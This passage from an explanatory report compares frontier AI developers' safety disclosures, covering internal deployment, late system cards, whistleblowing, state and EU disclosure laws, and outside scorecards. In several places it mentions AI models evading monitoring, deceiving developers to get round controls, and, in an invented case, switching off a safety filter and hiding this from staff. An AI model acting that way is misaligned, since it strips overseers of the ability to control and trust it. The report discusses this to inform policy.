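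Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what companies should publish instead. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. These can include models that customers also use, because a flaw in one could spread to its successors. They sort the information into four categories. The table compares examples of what Anthropic and OpenAI have published with what the researchers ask for.

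| Category | What outsiders should learn | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on AI research tasks, and their share of computing power | Early test results for Mythos; an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview | How its smaller models relate to its flagship |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work alone, and how much of their work experts review | Its R&D Automation Index; wide internal use of Mythos late in its development | Researchers' use of its coding agent to monitor and debug the training of later versions |
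| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Holes that a METR researcher found in three weeks of attacking its monitoring | How it watches internal coding agents for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what happens after worrying behaviour | A 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | Its policy on raising concerns, and the roles of its oversight and incident teams |

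Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its safety framework. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No other disclosure shows outsiders so clearly how fast a developer is handing its research over to AI. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors could distort the trend.

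The index also leaves out how closely people check the work. Suppose Claude leads 260 of 1,000 changes to a training system. If experts review 95% of those, 13 go in without expert review, and if they review half, 130 do. The index would be 26% in both cases. The share of training changes that a human expert reviews is one of the four facts Charnock and colleagues most want published. The other three are how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond.

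They want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A fixed schedule would cover models that never reach customers, and it would suit internal models because companies keep retraining and reusing them without any event as clear as a launch.

Companies have reasonable objections to such disclosure. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research might prompt competitors to speed up, and a detailed account of the monitoring would help a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and giving regulators or trusted reviewers the rest. They admit that companies would still fear a regulator disliking what it reads, and that outsiders can't easily check a report without access to the models. They also warn that a duty to disclose may discourage companies from examining themselves closely.

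The summer's incidents exposed a gap in their definition. The models at Hugging Face were being tested, not doing privileged work for OpenAI, so a company could follow the definition exactly and leave them out. Reports on internal AI should therefore cover models in training and testing whenever those models can reach shared systems or the internet.

A company can also publish a framework without committing to binding rules. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework, which supplements its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely.

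### Late and missing system cards

Some public models have also gone without a card, at least for a time. OpenAI released its research agent Deep Research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March and issued a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no system card for it, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

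Google had called its release experimental, and OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. But both companies chose the labels that excused them. An experimental model can harm people as easily as a finished one, and a card published three weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been quicker to publish safety information for their leading models. Both did so on the day of release for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

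### What staff may say

When a company publishes late or leaves something out, its employees may be the only people who know, and some have signed agreements that stop them from saying so. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it. The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that asked developers not to enforce such terms against people who raise concerns about risk.

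A good written whistleblowing policy may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable, but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her critical memoir. The book is mostly not about AI safety, but the ruling would probably make employees who are worried about a model more reluctant to speak publicly.

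Some staff do speak openly. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of catastrophe while working for Anthropic. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra, waited until he had resigned to write that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson was criticizing the companies' culture, and in the passage Mowshowitz quotes he does not claim that the system cards were false. Still, he knew better than almost anyone what went into them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week. Mowshowitz writes that the company felt forced to, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was punishing dissent.

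Companies need confidentiality agreements, since an employee could otherwise publish a model's security flaws. A non-disparagement agreement can also forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. If its terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they are satisfied or because they signed the agreement.

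## What the law requires developers to disclose

Since January 2026, California has banned contracts that stop certain employees of frontier developers from warning officials about a catastrophic danger. The rule protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. A safety researcher who talks to a newspaper, or an engineer whose job doesn't involve these risks, has to rely on older whistleblower laws.

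The rule is part of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

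The European Union's AI Act covers similar topics. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies with the most advanced models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the details.

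### The rules side by side

The table draws on these texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
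|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; penalties from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
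| Which harms count | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | As California | As California | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and other systemic risks; no fixed number |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments | As California | As California, plus the audit report with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
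| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | As California, plus a statement of who owns the company | As New York | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | The same, but officials must agree to a different schedule | As New York | Covered by the framework; full report due only before a model goes on the market |
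| Audit | None | None | Independent, every year | Outside testing of models, with exceptions; no yearly compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York had planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

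### Which dangers and incidents count

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harms large enough to meet its numerical thresholds. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A billion-dollar cyberattack may therefore fall outside the definition if a hacker directs the model step by step. The harm must also occur in a single incident, so the definition would not cover criminals who use a chatbot to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, a total of $2 billion. Illinois kept the same definition in the final text of its law, *Public Act 104-0538*.

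Under the state laws, a developer can ignore the risk from information that is already public only if people can get it in similar form from somewhere other than an AI model. This rules out developers' common argument that they can leave out a danger because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The European Code is more lenient, at least on theft, because it exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

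Developers must report four kinds of incident to the states:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

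A thief could therefore copy an entire frontier model, and the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. Legislators chose this limit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

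Under the European Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

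The deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer that takes 54 days to notice a break-in, as OpenAI may have done with Australia's Medicare portal, can still report it on time. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the victims, although data-protection laws may. The reports also stay confidential, and California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

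### False statements, good faith and redactions

All three states forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans apply to any statement, so they should cover interviews and blog posts as well as system cards. The laws don't define "materially". In securities law the word refers to what a reasonable investor would care about, but a court applying SB 53 would have to decide whose concerns count.

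A false statement is allowed if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, for example, assumed that its filters against biological weapons were running everywhere, but they had been off for millions of contractors' conversations. If Anthropic didn't know, it acted in good faith, but a court would still have to ask whether a reasonable company would have checked.

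The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones. A start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about the model's dangers, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under these clauses.

Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules are sensible, but developers can often avoid them because they only have to publish "summaries" of their risk assessments, and a summary can leave out an awkward result without showing that anything is missing. An omission that makes the summary misleading breaks the law, but an outsider would first have to discover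 it.

### Whether any law demands a probability

None of the state laws requires developers to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Developers must summarise their assessments and the results, but they can choose their own method and scale, so they can lawfully describe a risk simply as "low".

The European Code comes closest to requiring numerical risk estimates. Signatories must estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, and the Code gives "probability: unlikely" as an acceptable example. Such wording leaves readers as uncertain about the size of the risk as Anthropic's "low" rating does.

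Signatories must also decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. This means all the systemic risks from the company's own model taken together. Unlike absolute risk, it excludes the risks from competitors' models.

The Code is demanding in other respects. The model report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that fail, and describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must include all test results relevant to the risk and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have now. A reader with all this could do much of the checking that METR did for Anthropic, but the Code only requires companies to give the full report to the AI Office, the Commission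 body that supervises these models.

### A safeguard failure before release

An invented case makes the practical differences easier to see. Suppose it is 2028, and a developer called Alder, with $2 billion in revenue, is about to release a frontier model in all four places. Alder has signed the European Code and promised in its published framework that a filter will screen every conversation for help with biological weapons. Ten days before the release, an engineer finds that the filter doesn't run when a user uploads a document. Staff have been using the model with this gap for two months, and nobody has been hurt.

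In the three states, Alder doesn't have to file an incident report, because the failure caused no harm and the model deceived nobody. If Alder repairs and retests the filter, it can release the model with a system card that describes the working filter. It can probably leave out the two months when the filter failed. If Alder has assessed the catastrophic risk from its staff's use of the model, it must send officials a summary, which stays confidential.

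Alder would face much stricter legal consequences if it released the model with the gap still open, because it would be breaking its own framework and any claim that the filter screens every conversation would be knowingly false. If each state treated these as two violations, California could fine Alder up to $2 million, and New York and Illinois up to $4 million each, for a total of up to $10 million. Alder might instead drop the promise from its framework. It would have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so customers could be using the model before they learned of it. But leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might mislead them.

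Illinois law also requires an audit. The auditor can ask for any records reasonably needed to check whether Alder has complied. The auditor would probably find the failure and might discuss it when assessing Alder's internal controls. Alder must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Since audits are annual, the public might read about the failure a year after it happened.

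The AI Office should hear much earlier. Alder must send it a full model report, describing the model's safeguards and their limitations, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office agrees, Alder can send a shorter interim report by then and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one. Alder would find it hard to justify leaving out a recent failure of its main protection against biological weapons. The Code also forbids Alder to go ahead until it has determined, by its own criteria, that the risk is acceptable.

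Now suppose that, during ordinary work, the model itself had switched off the filter and hidden this from staff. If this materially raised catastrophic risk, Alder would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, even though the gap in protection would be the same.

No jurisdiction would clearly require Alder to tell the public about a failure it repaired before release. That is partly reasonable, since developers fix many faults before a launch and a notice about each one would make the important ones easy to miss. But a gap that went unnoticed for two months suggests that Alder doesn't check its safeguards often enough, and customers would want to know that even after the repair.

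### Two documents for one company

Developers can meet the duty to report on each new model by including the required information in a system card. The framework requirement is harder to meet, because a state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's compliance framework are meant to meet this requirement, and both companies also have voluntary policies.

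This lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document and the promises it is surer of keeping in the one a state can enforce. For example, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard, so Anthropic could comply with the law and still deserve the criticism.

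Amodei's defence that Anthropic needs flexibility has some force. If a company could be fined for missing any experimental goal it published, it would publish fewer of them. The law still applies to the voluntary document, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer tells people about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can change its voluntary policy but can't falsely claim to have followed it. Readers can compare the two documents and ask why any promise appears only in the voluntary one.

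### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI wrote the framework itself, so if courts accept that defence, companies will gain from writing unclear frameworks. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI or any other developer under the law.

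The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. It can request information without alleging a violation, and it does not appear to have made a finding against any developer since. But the Act allows it to fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so misleading the Commission is a bigger legal risk for a company than publishing a vague system card.

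### Federal proposals and the White House accord

A federal law could replace much of this state law, as the draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices would have done. A national law with the same requirements would save companies from filing similar reports in several states, but a weaker one could remove the ban on misleading statements or the Illinois audit requirement.

California and New York can let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if the substitute included independent audits.

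For now, the federal measures are voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' alert on Illinois. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power would bring a model under the review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

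On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still have some legal effect in California, because a developer that falsely claimed to follow it might be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

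### Better disclosure or more boilerplate

California's legislators justified SB 53 by finding that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. The law deals well with late and missing reports. A frontier developer must now publish its report on or before the day it releases a model, which rules out delays like xAI's with Grok 4. A company also can't skip the report by deciding for itself that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because SB 53 defines frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The legal duty also applies to careless competitors, so being open puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage.

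Critics can reply that companies will publish on time but say very little. Much of the basic information that SB 53 requires is trivial, such as the languages a model supports and the developer's web address. The penalties also discourage precision, because a company that promises to "stop all outside access within 24 hours" of a filter failure can be caught breaking that promise, while one that promises "appropriate measures" probably can't. Disclosures can then become as generic as the warnings about AI in many companies' annual reports.

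The law isn't the only cause of this vagueness, because Stelling and colleagues found the same evasive phrases in frameworks before SB 53 took effect. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of their approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. To reduce the vagueness, the office could, for instance, require probability ranges or a list of safeguard failures.

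Auditors will help less with vague frameworks. New York dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year.

The European requirement for specific evidence is more promising, but only if officials have time to read the evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The states' threshold is ten times higher, but Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than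 200 by 2030.

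## Scorecards that rate developers' disclosures

Outside groups read AI developers' public documents and grade them. Their scorecards let journalists, investors and job applicants compare companies quickly. But the scorecards measure different things, so a company can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

### How documents become grades

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the promises in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion one of seven scores, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. Only the framework counts, so a company can't gain points with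 a good system card.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, records whether information is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators and awarded a point for each sufficient disclosure. A company gets the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model (such as training data and electricity), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

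*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated this kind of check. A program searches the web for a model's documentation, then three language models label each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Safety tests make up 25% of the score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks make up another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

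The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four and relies most on expert opinion. The institute's staff send each company a 35-question survey and collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to lawsuits and military contracts. Seven experts then grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

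| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI study | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Promises, public information and some actual conduct | Promises, and how specific they are | Whether information is public | Whether information is public and detailed |
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | Two team members, separately | Three language models |
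| Can companies respond? | They can answer a survey before the grading | The study describes no round of replies | Yes, to draft scores | No |
| Do raters agree? | Unknown, because individual grades are confidential | No published rate; researchers revised scores until few disagreements remained | 89.4% before discussion | No published comparison with human raters |

Only Wan and colleagues report a rate of agreement, and some agreement happens by luck. Companies averaged about 31 points before they replied to their draft scores. Two people handing out points at random at that rate would agree

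0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 57%

of the time. The actual rate is much better, but it still left 138 disagreements, or about 11 per company, for the scorers to settle by discussion. Google finished only two points ahead of Amazon.

### From a quotation to a score

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company justifies leaving a danger out of its framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that act autonomously or copy themselves. It explained that studies of the likelihood of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen.

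Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for this. On their scale, 10% means a company barely acknowledges the subject, 25% means it partially addresses the subject, and 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps.

A scorer must first decide whether the criterion requires any reason or a good one. Cohere gave a reason, which most of the twelve companies did not, so a scorer who required only a reason might have awarded 25% or even 50%. A stricter scorer could rightly object that weak research makes a danger uncertain, not small, and so is a poor excuse for ignoring it. But that objection concerns the quality of Cohere's reasoning, and the researchers say their criteria test whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good.

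OpenAI scored higher on the same criterion, although it gave only general conditions for including a danger, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. It didn't explain why the dangers it left out failed to meet them. Meta's framework did much the same, but Meta got no more than 10%. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can work out a different result.

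The final grade also depends on how much the criterion counts. Suppose it makes up a tenth of its group, which is a quarter of the total. Raising Cohere's score from 10% to 50% would then add

40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 point

to its overall score. Cohere would still be last, but Meta leads Google DeepMind by just one point, so a single judgement of this size could erase the difference between them.

### The latest results

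The table gives the results for the best-known developers. The last column counts only the ten indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that concern a model's risks and the measures its developer took against them. A dash means the company was not rated.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing | SaferAI | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Transparency Index, risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
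|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | 34% | 46 | 7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | 33% | 35 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | C (2.01) | B- | 20% | 41 | 3 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 31 | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D | – | 26 | 0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% | 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | – | 32 | 2 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | – | 18 | 1 |
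| Amazon | – | – | 18% | 39 | 5 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% | – | – |

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index uses evidence only up to 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 in the winter edition to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

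SaferAI's other scores were 24% for the Emirati company G42, 16% for NVIDIA, 11% for Magic, 10% for Naver and 8% for Cohere. These scores are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with others that have managed risk for decades. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so some of these percentages may be out of date.

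IBM led the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index with 95 points, ahead of the business-software companies Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The image company Midjourney tied with xAI for last place. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* overstates the change by presenting it as a general retreat. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several harder to satisfy. The index also added four companies, whose scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) average 21.5. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

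Some companies became more secretive. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions that it had disclosed a year earlier.

In the AI Transparency Atlas, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most smaller developers scored between 40% and 65%. The largest gap was in disclosures about deceptive behaviour by models, where developers lost 148 of 200 possible points (four for each of 50 models). They lost 124 of 200 on invented answers and 116 on child safety.

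Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered technical subjects such as a model's architecture and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially. Only interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, was clearly below half, at about 20%. The researchers conclude that safety-critical subjects often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but most of the figures they quote are higher. These figures probably overstate disclosure across the site as a whole, since Rao and colleagues found substantive information about risk in only about 2% of its cards.

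### Why the same company ranks so differently

xAI's results vary the most. It is in the top group of the Atlas, tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and has an F in the AI Safety Index. Part of the explanation is that the scorers looked at different models. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusing harmful requests, resisting attacks and preventing dangerous uses. These subjects carry a lot of weight in their scheme. Wan and colleagues scored the older Grok 3 and asked much more about training data and how people use the model, which xAI barely discloses.

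The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also considered conduct. They criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. A company can document its refusal tests well and still deserve an F for its product's behaviour. But the 80% score differs so much from the other results that Mamirov and colleagues should check a sample of their program's scores against human ratings.

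Meta and Google DeepMind switch places because SaferAI's study gives credit only for what a framework commits a company to do, while the AI Safety Index rewards safety research and outside testing, and Google DeepMind does more of both. In SaferAI's study, Meta had the best score of the twelve, 41%, for working out how its models could cause a disaster. One of its published scenarios describes a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, another broad scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues reply that the results complement each other because they measure different parts of safety practice.

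A total score can also hide the part a reader cares about. OpenAI is six points behind Google in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but it scores seven to Google's three on risks and safeguards. It loses most of its points for not disclosing what goes into its models, where it scored at most 3 out of 34. This matters to authors whose books OpenAI may have used for training, and to anyone studying the industry's demand for electricity. The risks and safeguards score is more useful to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI discloses dangers. IBM's total of 95 means that it is very open about its Granite models, but it doesn't measure whether they are safer than Claude.

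### Rewards for effort and length

A developer can raise its score by assigning more staff to reporting. Wan and colleagues sent each company a draft, and the companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 disclosures. Their scores rose by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did so, and one that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the report on Anthropic with help from an AI agent built on Claude, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had taken part.

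Wan and colleagues accept that effort strongly affects the scores, but they think that effort reflects how much a company values transparency. The process also gets companies to publish information, which is its purpose. For example, eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, some of them because of the index. Other points are less informative, since a company can earn one by stating that it doesn't have a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the supplier that does.

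Longer documents have an advantage in the Atlas and in SaferAI's study, because each additional subject can earn points. Mamirov and colleagues reply that vague statements score less than specific ones and that comparisons over time will expose companies that write to score well. These checks should discourage empty headings, but they won't catch a detailed false claim, because the three language models judge only what the documents contain.

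### Promises that count as deeds

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best competitor on each criterion. They reasonably present this as evidence that stronger frameworks are feasible. But a company could reach 54% by copying paragraphs from its competitors' frameworks, without changing how it tests or safeguards its models.

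xAI shows how far a framework can be from practice. Its draft set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. A scorer who graded only the draft would have given xAI credit for limits that didn't restrain it.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write detailed promises and then break them, and underrate careful companies that publish little. They defend the method by arguing that developers should document these practices publicly, even if that exposes them to lawsuits. They add that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

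The AI Safety Index covers some conduct, such as models' results on outside safety tests, but much of its evidence still comes from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the index's 2026 survey. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### When candour costs points

A company that discloses a weakness can draw criticism that less open companies avoid. OpenAI was the only developer to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it admitted that some testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute advised only OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier, though some of the other companies may also finish testing late without saying so.

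Any penalty was small, because OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain. The reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave, so they sometimes reward candour. But they disagreed about how to grade a company with no published whistleblowing policy and no reported cases of retaliation. Some found little to grade, while others counted the lack of reported cases in its favour. The second approach could benefit a developer that hides its problems well.

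The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies full credit for disclosing bad news about their models. A company can therefore score well while disclosing that its model is dangerous, so the index is a poor guide to whether anyone should use the model.

### The graders' own positions

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and two of its ten indicators on information sharing reflect its own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can be open about the dangers of its systems and still oppose a ban. If reviewers weighted every indicator equally, these two would make up a fifth of one domain and about 3% of the overall grade. That is too little to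 explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but enough to move a company across a grade boundary.

Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. xAI received an F, which suggests that the donation didn't bias the grading in its favor. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them. It publishes the evidence they saw but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh or generous reviewer changed a result.

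SaferAI has a more direct conflict, because it helped G42 write the framework that came third in its study. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so a sceptical reader can check G42's scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that another team member reviewed his work.

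The scorecards also share evidence. The Future of Life Institute assesses safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and research, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. Both organisations put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead on frameworks. Because they worked partly from the same material, their agreement supports that ranking less strongly than agreement between two separate investigations would.

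## Tests for whether a disclosure is adequate

Company-wide grades do little to help a reader decide how far to rely on a single prospectus or system card. Industry critics and a former industry employee have proposed standards for what companies should tell the public, and medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades.

### What critics have asked for

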